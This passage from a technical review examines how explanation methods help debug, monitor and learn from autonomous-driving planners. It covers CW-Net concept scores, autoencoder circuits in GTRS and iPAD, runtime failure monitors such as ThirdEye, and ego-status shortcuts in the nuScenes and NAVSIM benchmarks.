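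In a simplified version with invented numbers, the reward is 2t − 5s − 4c, where t is the score for "moving with traffic", s for "approaching stopped vehicle" and c for "close to cyclist". For the path that carries on, t = 0.9, s = 0.7 and c = 0.1, so the reward is −2.1. For the path that stops, all three scores are 0.1 and the reward is −0.7, which is higher, so the car stops. If an engineer sets s to zero for both paths, the rewards become 1.4 and −0.2 and the car drives on, which shows that the stopped-vehicle score made the car stop.

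An ordinary probe can find a concept in a layer even if the planner never uses it. In CW-Net, the signal can reach the reward only through the concept scores, so the scores are faithful to the planner by construction. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* attributes this direct link to the main version of the design.

The guarantee covers each score's effect on the car's behaviour, but not whether the score measures what its name describes. A high score for "approaching stopped vehicle" made the car stop, whether or not there was a stopped vehicle. The scores could also encode information that their names don't mention. Because the two new layers train together, the classifier might learn to give 0.70 for a stopped van and 0.74 for a stopped van with a cyclist beside it, if the difference helps the reward layer. A driver who reads "approaching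 stopped vehicle" on the display would not know that the cyclist had any influence.

CW-Net is only partly a post-hoc method. It keeps the trained layers of an existing planner but adds a new final stage, and the resulting planner drives the car. The explanations are faithful to this new planner and apply to the original only to the extent that the new one copies its behaviour. Tomov reports that driving capability differed by less than 1% when the team compared CW-Net with leading driving algorithms. That is a small difference to accept in return for readable scores, but it is little evidence about rare failures. If a planner fails in one scene in 1,000, a copy could decide differently in every one of those scenes and still agree with the original 99.9% of the time.

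#### The cone

Motional used a robotaxi with a safety driver. The car ran an earlier, experimental version of the company's learned planner, which Tomov describes as competitive but with "notable gaps". On one stretch, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed that the cone was the reason. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. The CW-Net display had been showing a stopped vehicle ahead, though none was there.

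Removing the cone was a real intervention, and it disproved the driver's guess. It did not prove the alternative, which needs its own test. CW-Net makes such a test easy, for example by holding the stopped-vehicle score at zero and checking whether the planner then drives on. Before making a repair, an engineer would still need to find out what in the sensor data looked like a vehicle, because the display shows only that the planner acted as if one were there. Tomov puts this behaviour down to the planner's past training data. To find the actual trigger, an engineer could apply attribution to the concept score instead of the braking command, or remove other objects from the scene.

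Tomov writes that the explanation helped the researchers understand, predict and "ultimately resolve" the behaviour, but describes neither the repair nor a new test. MIT News says engineers could use such data to make repairs. On the published evidence, this case reached the third step.

#### The cyclist

In the other case, the car stopped whenever it approached a cyclist, and the safety driver took this to mean that the planner had detected the cyclist. But the display showed a low score for "close to cyclist", and the driver became more cautious.

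Later analysis justified the caution. The Rundown explains that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner had no input for cyclists. The planner chose paths that would have led to a collision, and a backup braking system overrode them. MIT News says the model was not properly configured to detect the cyclist, which is easy to misread as a fault in perception. Retraining the detector would not have fixed the problem, because the planner would still not have received its output.

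The case also limits Tomov's claim for the method, that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. This is true when the planner brakes, but here something else applied the brakes. An engineer needs to know which component acted before an explanation of the planner is relevant.

Counting successful stops would not have revealed this fault, which had also removed a layer of protection without anybody noticing. If the planner ignores cyclists, only the backup protects them, and the tiny joint miss rate calculated earlier for two independent systems no longer applies.

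The engineers could probably have found the fault without CW-Net, however. A list of the planner's inputs would have shown that cyclists were missing, and a record of which component gave the braking command would have pointed to the backup. The display was useful because it gave somebody a reason to look, but the proof came from the investigation afterwards. Neither Motional nor MIT describes connecting the missing input and testing the planner again.

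#### Reading the display correctly

The concept scores can be wrong. The Rundown notes that the validation results include misclassified concepts, and alarms for rare concepts are especially likely to be false. Suppose a cyclist is close in 100 of 10,000 scenes, and a classifier detects 90 of them but also raises a false alarm in 5% of the other 9,900. That makes 495 false alarms, so only 90 of its 585 alarms (15%) are right. An engineer who investigated each alarm as a possible planner fault would spend most of the time on scenes with no cyclist nearby.

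False alarms like these don't make the explanation unfaithful, because the reward layer uses the mistaken score. But they make the display a poor guide to what is on the road, and an engineer can't tell from a low cyclist score alone whether the planner lacks an input or the classifier made an error.

Most of the measured evidence for CW-Net concerns predicting the car's behaviour, not repairing faults. One online study had 9 Motional experts and 30 non-experts, and a separate study of situational awareness analysed data from 99 people, according to The Rundown. The larger study compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering, which is a fairer comparison than no information. People predicted the car's behaviour better with the concepts, including during surprising events. The recordings for that study were made on public roads while a person drove the car manually,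 so the planner's choices had no consequences.

Better prediction helps a safety driver decide when to take over and may help an engineer choose the next experiment. But The Rundown reports, based on the researchers' project page, that drivers needed time to interpret the displayed probabilities. At 25 metres per second, a car travels 50 metres during two seconds of reading. According to the project page, CW-Net is a proof of concept, tested with few scenarios and one type of planner.

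### Linking units to a planner's grades

In a July 2026 study from the German car-parts supplier AUMOVIO, Motzkus and Bernhard tried to directly change the behaviour of GTRS and iPAD, two research planners that score candidate paths. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the layer just before the scoring, where each planner represents each path as a list of numbers. GTRS is easier to analyse because it has a separate output, or head, for each grade, such as those for avoiding collisions, keeping to drivable road or obeying traffic lights, so an engineer can check which of the autoencoder's units affect which grade.

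Running the full planner once for every unit would take too much computing, so Motzkus and Bernhard first made a shortlist using gradients:

estimated influence = ∂f/∂z × (z − z̄)

Here f is the grade, z is the unit's activity for one path and z̄ is its average activity. They then ran the exact test on each shortlisted unit, setting its activity to the average, recalculating the grade and recording the size of the change. Finally, they dropped every link that was weak compared with the strongest one for the same head. The remaining links form a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for one kind of behaviour.

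The shortlist can leave out important units, which then never get the exact test, because gradients are zero at a cap, as in the braking example. If the vehicle evidence there (v = 0.8) has an average of 0.1, its estimated influence is 0 × 0.7 = 0, even though setting v to 0.1 would cut the command from 1 to 0.4.

Some heads may well have this problem. Motzkus and Bernhard point out that a grade for obeying traffic lights is at its maximum whenever the scene has no traffic light, so a high grade reflects only the absence of a violation. Because attribution works best on strong signals, they recommend that future planners score violations instead and reverse the result afterwards.

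#### A car ahead and a red light

Motzkus and Bernhard applied the analysis to a group of units that were active when another car was in front. These units affected every head of GTRS. Much of this is reasonable, since the car ahead limits progress and shows where the road goes. For candidate paths that would probably hit the car, the same units had a much stronger effect on the grades for collisions and time to collision, as they should.

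Unexpectedly, unit 58, one of the car-ahead units, influenced the grade for traffic lights. A car close in front often means there is a junction or a queue at a light, and the planner had apparently learned to treat the car as a sign of a traffic light. This shortcut is similar to the one Codevilla and colleagues found with low speed, and it could cause trouble at a red light where no car is waiting.

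The exact test changes the unit and measures the grade, so it gives causal evidence about the planner's internals. Nobody has yet shown that the shortcut leads to a wrong choice on the road, so this case stopped at a well-supported hypothesis. An engineer could test it by editing the waiting car out of recordings of red lights and checking whether the traffic-light grade for driving on goes up. The benchmark is little help here because GTRS already scores 0.9987 out of 1 for traffic lights, which leaves almost no room for a fault to show.

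#### The unused rear camera

The other planner, iPAD, appeared to ignore its rear camera. Motzkus and Bernhard removed the planner's inputs one at a time, and removing the rear camera changed none of the code units. They also found no measurable gradient from the planner's output back to that camera. A zero gradient alone could be due to a cap, but the two results together are strong evidence that iPAD ignored the camera in the scenes they tested.

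They suggest that the training data did not require the planner to use it, and that other planners trained on NAVSIM, the benchmark of recorded scenes, may also fail to use it. This could matter a great deal on a motorway, where a faster car may be approaching from behind when the planner changes lanes.

Engineers could omit the camera, which saves money but leaves the planner without the information a camera could provide, or they could change the training so that the planner has to use the camera. Motzkus and Bernhard propose both repairs without carrying out either. Before retraining, an engineer should check that the camera's pictures reach the network, since a broken connection would produce the same results. Like the planner with no input for cyclists, iPAD could score well in tests without the missing information. Finding the gap did not require knowing what any unit meant.

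### Switching off three units

Motzkus and Bernhard did carry out a repair on GTRS. Their analysis had picked out unit 177, which seemed to have a negative influence on several heads. Units 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it and also influential. They set all three to zero for every path, let the planner choose again, and scored its choices on the NAVSIM evaluation scenes. The scores come from the benchmark, not from the planner's own grades:

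| Measure | Before | Three units off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Drivable road | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The change greatly improved safety, cutting the shortfall from a perfect score by about half for drivable road and by two thirds for collisions. It takes effect at once, without new data or retraining. Because the rest of the network stays identical, chance differences between training runs can't explain the result.

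However, the loss of progress suggests a simpler reading, that the change may have helped just by making the planner more cautious. In the examples that Motzkus and Bernhard show, the altered planner gives up risky, fast paths for more moderate ones that stay in the lane. A planner that left the road as often as this one did would probably gain from almost any change that made it more cautious. In scores of this kind, the grades for collisions and drivable road multiply the others. As a rough measure of the trade-off, the product of the average collision and drivable-road grades rose 24%, from 0.68 to 0.85, while progress fell 16%.

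An engineer could make the planner more cautious without an autoencoder by giving the safety grades more weight when it chooses a path. A fair test would be to adjust those weights until progress fell to 0.538 and then compare the collisions. If reweighting did just as well, there would be no reason to think the three units held a particular fault.

#### How much came from the autoencoder

The starting point also needs attention. Inserting an autoencoder disturbs the planner, because the rebuilt activity never quite matches the original. Motzkus and Bernhard tried several sizes, and with the standard top-k design the overall score changed a lot even when nobody switched anything off:

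| Version of GTRS | Driving score |
|---|---|
| No autoencoder | 0.524 |
| 64 units, at most 16 active | 0.485 |
| 128 units, at most 32 active | 0.418 |
| 256 units, at most 64 active | 0.496 |
| 1,024 units, at most 64 active | 0.510 |
| 1,024 units, at most 128 active | 0.552 |
| 256 units, at most 64 active, three switched off | 0.593 |

Switching off the units gives a gain of 0.096 over the same autoencoder with them left on, 0.069 over the original planner, and only 0.041 over the best of the larger autoencoders. That larger autoencoder beat the original planner by 0.028, although nobody had diagnosed a fault in it.

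Motzkus and Bernhard chose the 256-unit version, accepting a lower driving score to get units that are easier to interpret. They wanted separate units to track known quantities such as speed, acceleration and the driving command. On this measure the 256-unit version scored 0.845, against 0.760 for the version that drove best. Larger autoencoders are also more likely to memorise particular scenes.

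The middle rows of the table are more worrying. The 128-unit version preserved 98% of the variation in the layer's activity but lowered the planner's score by 0.106 points, while the 64-unit version preserved less and lowered it by only 0.039. The best and worst of these five versions are 0.134 apart, which is more than the 0.096 change from switching off the three units. The planner chooses among many similar paths, so a slight disturbance can probably make it switch from one to another. The 0.096 change is therefore not clear evidence of a fault.

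Motzkus and Bernhard report no control with random units. A 256-unit autoencoder has 2,763,520 possible sets of three. If an engineer switched off 100 random sets that were about as active as units 177, 59 and 71, and none came close to 0.593, chance would be an unlikely explanation. They also don't report choosing the units on different scenes from those they used for the final score, and units chosen to suit one set of scenes will tend to look better on those scenes than on others.

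#### A repair without a diagnosis

Nobody has said what unit 177 represents. Motzkus and Bernhard singled it out because its influence was negative, which they took as a sign of possible harm. But a unit that detects danger should lower the safety grade of a dangerous path, and switching it off would make the planner more likely to choose such paths. The reason to think unit 177 was different is that the scores improved when it was switched off.

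The sign may also be unreliable. Suppose a unit lowers a grade at a constant rate of 0.5, and its activity in four scenes is 0, 0, 0 and 0.8, with an average of 0.2. The formula above gives 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and −0.3, which average zero. If the unit's activity and the formula's results are averaged over the same scenes, the sign of the average result depends on how the grade's sensitivity to the unit varies between scenes, not on whether the unit raises or lowers the grade.

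The study is an unusual example of debugging because it includes an intervention, a change to the planner and a new test, but the hypothesis was only that these units do harm. In the bridge example, the engineers knew to test dark cars in the shade because they knew what the network had got wrong. Without knowing what unit 177 represents, engineers can't tell which situations to recheck. The unit might have helped the planner pull out around a parked van or get clear of a junction, and the loss of progress is consistent with both.

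The new test was also limited. Motzkus and Bernhard describe their aim as better closed-loop behaviour, but they evaluated the planner on NAVSIM, which they themselves class as open-loop. Only a simulator or a test track can show whether the altered planner would drive more safely or hesitate so much that another vehicle hit it from behind.

### Repairs in production cars

No carmaker seems to have published an account of how a post-hoc explanation led to a repair in a car on sale. Tesla and Honda have both changed their braking software during investigations into phantom braking, but the public documents do not describe how the engineers worked out what to change. Tesla's early 2022 updates could have come from a heat map, a higher threshold or a larger training set.

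Carmakers' silence is only weak evidence that they don't use such methods, because they have good reasons not to publish the results. A published diagnosis would help competitors, and it would help plaintiffs even more. Honda won in court by arguing that an imperfect system is not necessarily defective, and that argument is harder to make once the company's own engineers have written down the cause of a fault.

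The research cases may also make the methods look slightly better than they are. Motional's planner had known gaps, and GTRS often left the drivable road, so there were plenty of faults to find. In a mature system the remaining faults are rarer, and an engineer may have only a handful of recordings to work from. Large fleets partly make up for this. If Tesla's cars saved camera images for even a tenth of the 25,731 incidents in the company's data, HUDD or one of its successors would have more than 2,500 failures to sort.

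## Can an explanation warn of a failure while the car is driving?

When engineers use explanations for debugging, the failure has already happened, and they have a recording and time to study it. A runtime monitor checks the model while the car is driving and raises an alarm when a failure seems likely. Heat maps might help here, because the network may already be responding to the wrong parts of the image before the car leaves its lane. Nobody can study heat maps in traffic, so a program has to turn each map into a number and check whether it is too high.

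### Scoring the image

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) describes SelfOracle, an earlier monitor that scores the camera image itself. SelfOracle uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. Because the autoencoder learns only from normal driving, it rebuilds familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the average squared pixel difference between the original image and the rebuilt one.

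To set the threshold, they fit a gamma distribution, a curve for positive numbers with a long tail on the right, to the scores from normal driving. In their example, the curve has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, so the average normal score is 15 ÷ 392 = 0.038. The threshold is 0.056 for a false alarm rate of 5% in normal cases, and 0.065 for a rate of 1%.

SelfOracle was tested on three steering networks in the Udacity driving simulator, with darkness, rain, snow and fog added. With the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, one of the best versions warned of 77% of crashes and departures from the road. It raised false alarms in 4.6% of normal driving, but in 11.9% of the driving in altered conditions that did not lead to a failure. Warnings came as much as six seconds before a failure, though Stocco and Calzana caution that this may be partly because the conditions worsened gradually.

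### Scoring the heat map

A fault inside the steering network doesn't change the camera image, so SelfOracle can easily miss it. Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, therefore score the network's heat maps instead. Their tool works in five steps:

1. Make 20 noisy copies of each camera frame, compute the gradient of the steering angle for each copy, and average the results. This method is called SmoothGrad.
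2. Reduce the heat map to one score. The options are its average brightness, its average change since the previous frame, and the error of an autoencoder trained on heat maps from normal driving.
3. Take the highest score in each short window of frames. (They also tried the average, which worked less well.)
4. Fit a gamma distribution to the scores from normal driving and set the threshold so that 5% of them exceed it.
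5. While the car drives, raise an alarm whenever a window's score exceeds the threshold.

Stocco and colleagues used DAVE-2, NVIDIA's lane-keeping network, to steer a car at a constant 30 mph in the Udacity simulator. They counted driving in sunshine as normal. The car drove 51 laps in bad weather or darkness, and 20 laps in sunshine with deliberately damaged versions of the network, such as ones trained on wrongly labelled data. It left the road 349 times, about two thirds of them with the damaged networks. The researchers checked for an alarm one, two and three seconds before each failure.

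Using the score for change between frames, ThirdEye caught 99% of failures on average, and 44% of its alarms were correct. SelfOracle caught 86%, with 31% of its alarms correct. In the milder weather SelfOracle caught slightly more failures than ThirdEye (98% against 96%), but with the damaged networks it caught only 74% of failures, while ThirdEye caught all of them. One damaged network drove straight on at a right-hand bend. ThirdEye's score jumped a few seconds beforehand, while SelfOracle's rose only after the car had left the road and the picture had changed.

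This success does not show that the heat maps were faithful, because an alarm only needs a score that changes before failures. It is also unclear what the scores measure. Stocco and colleagues expected the maps to dim before a failure, yet the alarm goes off when the brightness score is high, and that version still caught 89% of failures. In their formula for change, increases and decreases in brightness cancel out, so a bright spot that moved from the lane line to the sky would score zero. The program may use the size of each change instead, since a gamma distribution requires positive scores.

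### Comparing several networks' answers

Another way to detect trouble is to measure how much the steering angles predicted by several networks differ. Engineers train the same design several times from different random starting numbers to produce a group of networks called a deep ensemble. Suppose five networks predict 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 degrees on a clear road, and −3, −1, 1, 5 and 8 degrees in fog. The average is 2 degrees both times, but the standard deviation rises from 0.06 to 4 degrees. A related method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network many times with different units switched off at random.

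Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, compared both methods with SelfOracle and ThirdEye. They used the same simulator and the same kinds of failure, 265 in all. The table gives their averages for warnings one to three seconds ahead, beside the earlier results:

| Monitor | Failures caught, 2022 | Alarms correct, 2022 | Failures caught, 2024 | Alarms correct, 2024 |
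|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 99% | 44% | 88% | 24% |
| SelfOracle | 86% | 31% | 79% | 60% |
| Dropout, 32 runs | – | – | 92% | 37% |
| Ensemble of 5 | – | – | 94% | 78% |
| Ensemble of 50 | – | – | 94% | 96% |

The ranking of the two older monitors reversed. On a combined score that counts missed failures more heavily than false alarms, ThirdEye had previously scored 85 to SelfOracle's 57, but now scored 66 to SelfOracle's 75. Grewal and colleagues had recalculated the detection windows from each recording's actual frame rate and given SelfOracle a stricter threshold. ThirdEye remained much better with the damaged networks, catching 95% of failures while SelfOracle caught 57%.

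The ensembles' lead is large, but the comparison favours them somewhat. Grewal and colleagues report each monitor at its best threshold, which allowed 5% false alarms for ThirdEye, 1% for SelfOracle and 0.1% for the ensembles. They seem to have picked these thresholds on the same laps that produced the final figures, and they had dozens of ensembles and dropout settings to choose from. The laps were also existing recordings, so the researchers apparently tested the ensembles on drives that other networks had steered.

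### What a heat map costs in the car

Grewal and colleagues also object that heat maps take too much computation. An ensemble of five models needed 2.5 milliseconds per image and SelfOracle needed 12.8 milliseconds, but they say ThirdEye is 105 times slower than deep ensembles. If they are comparing it with the ensemble of five, ThirdEye needs about 0.26 seconds per image. In that time, a car at 25 metres per second travels 6.6 metres, and a camera recording ten frames a second delivers two more images.

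The objection applies more to SmoothGrad than to heat maps in general. A plain gradient map needs about a twentieth of the computation, and VisualBackProp took only 2.0 milliseconds. Grewal and colleagues also ran everything on an ordinary processor, while a graphics chip could process the 20 noisy copies in parallel. But ThirdEye's results are for SmoothGrad only, and a faster map might not predict failures as well.

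Ensembles need few computing resources here because each steering network takes up only 4.7 megabytes. Running five copies of a large planner would take five times the computation of running one. A gradient map takes roughly as much computation as three runs of the network, so it could be more efficient than an ensemble in that case.

### 3.6 false alarms an hour

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% sounds low, but a monitor makes many checks. At one check a second, the calculation is

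false alarms per hour = 3,600 × 0.001 = 3.6

At ThirdEye's 5% threshold, the monitor would raise 180 false alarms an hour. The monitor with the 0.1% false-alarm rate would raise 360 in 100 hours. If one real failure occurs in that time and the monitor catches 94% of such failures, it raises an average of 0.94 correct alarms, so about one alarm in 380 is correct.

If each alarm triggered the brakes, the monitor would cause phantom braking. If each car drove 40 kilometres a day at an average of 50 km/h, 3.6 false alarms an hour would make the 695,000 Teslas in the American investigation brake needlessly two million times a day. The manufacturer's data listed 25,731 incidents in the whole investigation.

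The false-alarm rate has to fall to one in 3.6 million checks to reach one false alarm in 1,000 hours. By the rule of three, confirming that rate takes 3,000 hours of normal driving without a false alarm. A gamma curve fitted to a few laps can't replace that driving, because that far into the tail the threshold depends on the curve's assumed shape, not on data.

Engineers could require two alarms in a row, which would reduce false alarms to one in about 278 hours if they were independent. But the tunnel or low sun that caused the first alarm is usually still there a second later, so false alarms would be more frequent than that. Waiting for the second alarm also shortens the warning by a second.

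Handing control back to the driver is also difficult. A Level 2 driver is already supervising, and will soon ignore a warning that is nearly always false. A Level 3 driver may be looking away, and three seconds is very little time to understand a traffic situation. Stocco and colleagues base the three-second figure on studies of seat belts that tighten before a crash and on earlier work in the simulator at 30 mph. Braking at 7.5 m/s² stops a car in 1.8 seconds from 30 mph, but takes 3.3 seconds from 56 mph (25 m/s).

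An uncertain alarm may be better used to trigger steps that do little harm if it is false, such as tightening a seat belt or leaving a larger gap to the car ahead. A car could take these steps at a low alarm threshold and brake only when a separate check also finds danger.

### Monitors for current planners

More recent monitors are designed for planners that handle other traffic, and they use internal activity or planned paths instead of heat maps. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) left the planner unchanged and trained a small separate network, RiskMonitor, to predict whether a planned path would cause a collision. Its inputs are the planner's internal activity and the distances between the planned path and the predicted paths of other road users.

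In a closed-loop simulator built from real recordings, the car braked to a standstill whenever RiskMonitor predicted a high risk. This cut the collision rate of the planner UniAD from 63.9% to 23.7%. But the scenarios were all dangerous by design, so the test shows the benefit of braking much better than the drawbacks of braking needlessly.

The same problem affects RiskMonitor's precision. When it caught half the collisions in the simulator, 95% of its alarms were correct, but collisions made up 50.4% of the cases. It gave false alarms in 2.7% of the safe cases, which would be 96 an hour at one check a second. The rate would probably be lower in ordinary traffic, where fewer safe situations look dangerous. On ordinary recorded driving, where collisions are much rarer, 46.5% to 63.1% of alarms were correct, depending on the planner.

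*Argus* (2025) adds a way to return control to the planner once a hazard has passed. It checks the planned path for hazards and hands over to a simpler driving rule if the path is unsafe. A false alarm then makes the car drive cautiously for a short time instead of stopping completely.

A monitor may gain little from reading the planner's internal activity. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested this on recorded drives with the planner VAD. They counted a plan as a failure if its path was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's. They scored each monitor by the probability that it ranks a random failure above a random success, where 0.5 is guessing. A monitor that read VAD's internal activity scored 0.868. One that used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path scored 0.924, and adding the internal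 activity gave 0.917.

That comparison is partly circular, because the planned path also defines the failure. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated it for a different failure, paths that touched the edge of the road, which they identified from a map that the monitors did not receive. Monitors scored 0.780 using internal activity, 0.818 using the outside information and 0.802 using both. Alarms for unusual camera features, an idea close to SelfOracle's, scored 0.500 at predicting large path errors or collisions. An alarm that works in a simulator with heavy snow added may be useless for predicting a planner's everyday mistakes.

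Advani and colleagues did not test heat maps, but ThirdEye needs the same comparison. A sudden change in the steering angle might predict a departure from the lane as well as ThirdEye does, with almost no computation. All these results come from simulators or recordings, so they don't show how often such a monitor would interrupt a real drive.

### From an alarm to a diagnosis

An alarm that something is unusual does not explain what is wrong. Snow can trigger SelfOracle while the car is driving well, and a car with a damaged network can leave the road in sunshine without triggering it. ThirdEye starts from an explanation but reduces it to one number, which discards where the bright regions were. The number would be equally high for a fault in the network and for a patch of fog.

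Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, propose a monitor that gives a reason with its alarm. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a condition can be partly true, so rain might count as 0.7 heavy. The monitor relates operating conditions to how reliable the perception system is, and on recorded driving it identified conditions in which perception was reliable. An engineer learns when perception tends to fail, which could be enough to restrict where the system may operate, but still needs a separate analysis to find out what goes wrong inside the network.

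Stored alarms are useful to that engineer even if most are false, because a false alarm then takes up some storage and review time instead of causing an emergency stop. For each alarm, the car should save the frames before and after it, the speed and navigation command, the planner's output and the software version. The engineer can then rerun the same network, draw heat maps and paint suspected causes out of the frames. Computing time matters much less by then, so a monitor that needs little computation can choose the frames in the car and a slow explanation method can analyse them later.

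Two million alarms a day would still be too many to review. Engineers could start with alarms after which the driver intervened within a few seconds, and group the rest by heat map, as HUDD does. They also need recordings of interventions without an alarm and a random sample of ordinary driving, because otherwise they would study only the failures the monitor can already detect.

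## What have explanations taught about driving and driving data?

Engineers analyse a driving model mainly to repair it, but the analysis can also lead to knowledge discovery, learning something about the driving task, the data or human drivers that nobody put into the model by hand. Unlike the diagnosis of a fault, a discovery has to hold beyond one model. For example, braking for shadows would be a fault in one network, whereas finding that the recorded drivers slow down before shaded bends would be a discovery, because it is a fact about the drivers that doesn't depend on the network.

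A claimed discovery therefore needs a prediction that someone can test outside the model. Suppose heat maps suggest that a braking network responds to the front wheels of parked cars. An engineer might guess that turned wheels mean a car is about to pull out, and check this in new recordings of 1,000 parked cars. If 30 of the 100 cars with turned wheels pull out within five seconds, but only 9 of the other 900 do, then turned wheels do help predict pulling out, and a human driver could use them too. If the two rates are equal, the engineer has learned only about the network.

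By this standard, explanations have rarely produced new knowledge. NVIDIA's PilotNet learned to use lane lines and grass verges that nobody had labelled, but drivers already knew that these mark the edge of the road.

### Driving on the left

Countries that drive on the left are a good place to look for discoveries because their roads roughly mirror American ones. In *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering*, Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues (2025) adapted steering networks from American recordings to highways in Queensland, Australia. They trained four versions each of PilotNet and a deeper network, ResNet. One learned from the American images and another from the same images flipped left to right. The other two started from these and trained further on 30,000 Australian frames.

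For a random sample of test images, they computed integrated gradients and added up the scores to the left of the lane, inside it and to the right of it:

| Network and training data | Mean squared steering error | Left | Lane | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PilotNet, American | 343.59 | 25.3% | 42.2% | 32.5% |
| PilotNet, flipped | 930.03 | 75.0% | 21.0% | 4.4% |
| PilotNet, American then Australian | 4.17 | 41.2% | 48.5% | 10.3% |
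| PilotNet, flipped then Australian | 3.51 | 53.4% | 27.0% | 19.2% |
| ResNet, American | 359.57 | 16.1% | 32.1% | 51.8% |
| ResNet, flipped | 824.27 | 64.9% | 15.9% | 19.2% |
| ResNet, American then Australian | 4.18 | 44.0% | 27.1% | 28.9% |
| ResNet, flipped then Australian | 3.88 | 52.2% | 27.9% | 19.9% |

Flipping the training images moved the attribution to the left, as an engineer would hope for a car that drives on the left. But the PilotNet version with the largest share of attribution on the left steered worst, and an engineer who judged the adaptation by heat maps alone would have chosen it. The square root of its error is about 30 degrees, compared with 19 for the unflipped version and 2 for the versions trained on Australian roads.

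Mehraban and colleagues blame mirrored road signs and other reversed features for the poor predictions of the PilotNet trained only on flipped images. A simpler cause may be that the steering angles were not reversed along with the images, since the paper does not say whether they were. Flipping an image turns a left bend into a right bend, so a network trained on flipped images with the original angles would steer the wrong way. The predictions fit this explanation, as they tended to decrease when the correct angle increased (a slope of −0.47, where 1 would be perfect). However, the unflipped version also had a negative slope, though a weaker one (−0.18), so only retraining with reversed angles would settle the question.

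Flipping did help prepare the models for the Australian frames, reducing the squared error by 16% in PilotNet and 7% in ResNet. PilotNet's typical error fell from 2.04 degrees to 1.87. Mehraban and colleagues give one result per strategy, so chance differences between training runs could explain a gap this small.

The best versions of two quite different networks divided their attribution almost identically. The left edge may be the better guide on such roads, or the left region may receive more of the attribution because it covers more of the picture. One test outside the model would be to check whether human drivers in Queensland drift more where the left line has worn away than where the right one has. Nobody has reported such a test, and the steering results come only from recordings.

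### A planner without cameras

The clearest discovery about driving data is that a planner with no view of the road can outscore planners with cameras on a popular benchmark. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested such a planner on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 recorded scenes, mainly from Boston and Singapore. Its only input was 21 numbers encoding the car's recent path, speed and acceleration, and a command to go left, right or straight on. Its planned path over the next three seconds was on average 0.29 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, the best planner with cameras.

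Zhai and colleagues added the inputs step by step. With only the past path, the average error was 0.97 metres. Adding acceleration reduced it to 0.49, then speed to 0.35 and the command to 0.29. The last improvement is partly due to data leakage, because the command was derived from the recorded future. It was "left" if the car went on to move more than two metres to the left within three seconds.

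VAD had a lower collision rate than Zhai and colleagues' planner (0.14% against 0.19%), but the difference amounts to two or three of the 4,819 test samples. The collision check was also crude. It divided the road into half-metre squares and counted even the human drivers as colliding in about 2% of samples. Zhai and colleagues call their planner an "impractical toy" that could not drive on a real road.

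In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment without the past path, which they considered another possible leak, and still got an error of 0.35 metres. They traced this to the data, in which the car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of the recordings. Continuing straight at the current speed, with no network, gives an error of 0.83 metres. UniAD, a well-known camera planner, had a larger error, 1.03 metres, without data on the car's own motion.

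They then altered the inputs of VAD, which receives both camera images and the car's motion:

| Change to VAD's inputs | Average distance from the human's path | Paths that hit a kerb |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m | 2.47% |
| Snow added to the images | 0.45 m | 2.82% |
| All cameras blank | 0.46 m | 3.71% |
| Speed halved | 3.19 m | 2.83% |
| Speed raised by half | 3.20 m | 7.01% |

Blanking the cameras moved the planned path only nine centimetres further from the human's, even though VAD could no longer detect any objects. Any sensible planner plans a shorter path for a slower car, so the speed results are less damning than they look. The kerb column, which reports a measure Li and colleagues introduced, shows that the cameras did contribute something the distance measure failed to capture. But a planner can score well on the kerb measure by barely moving. With the speed set to zero, VAD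 planned to stay almost still and hit kerbs in only 1.23% of cases.

This shortcut is related to the causal confusion described earlier, in which a network repeats the driver's last action. It also meets the standard for a discovery, because anyone can count the straight stretches in the recordings without using a network. Zhai and colleagues found it by training a planner without cameras, and Li and colleagues by plain ablation, so neither group needed a heat map, counterfactual search or probe. Li and colleagues later examined the internal activity of two versions of their own simple planner. The activity was concentrated on the area ahead of the car in the version without the car's motion as an input, but moved to the area immediately around the car, and often behind it, when that input was added. They took this as a sign that the second version had learned almost nothing useful from the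 camera images, though pictures of the activity would have been weak evidence for that on their own.

### How later benchmarks responded

The finding changed how researchers build tests and planners. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, from Purdue, lets the car's motion enter the planner at only one point and cites both studies as the reason. To remove easy scenes from a benchmark, *NAVSIM* (2024) dropped every scene where a dummy driver that keeps its speed and direction scored above 0.8 out of 1. It also dropped scenes where the human driver scored below 0.8, which often meant faulty labels. The dummy's average score fell from 79% to 22%, while the human's rose from 91% to 95%. NAVSIM also takes the navigation command from the map instead of the car's recorded future path, and grades each planned path in a four-second simulation instead of measuring its distance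 from the human's.

These changes closed one shortcut but left another open. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced the camera input of the planner DrivoR with stored impressions of earlier drives within 20 metres of the same spot. These memories could provide the road layout and whether the place tends to be busy, but not the current position of any car or pedestrian. On the first version of NAVSIM, the planner scored 91.1 with memories, 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither. The memories therefore recovered 18.2 of the 20.8 points that the cameras had added.

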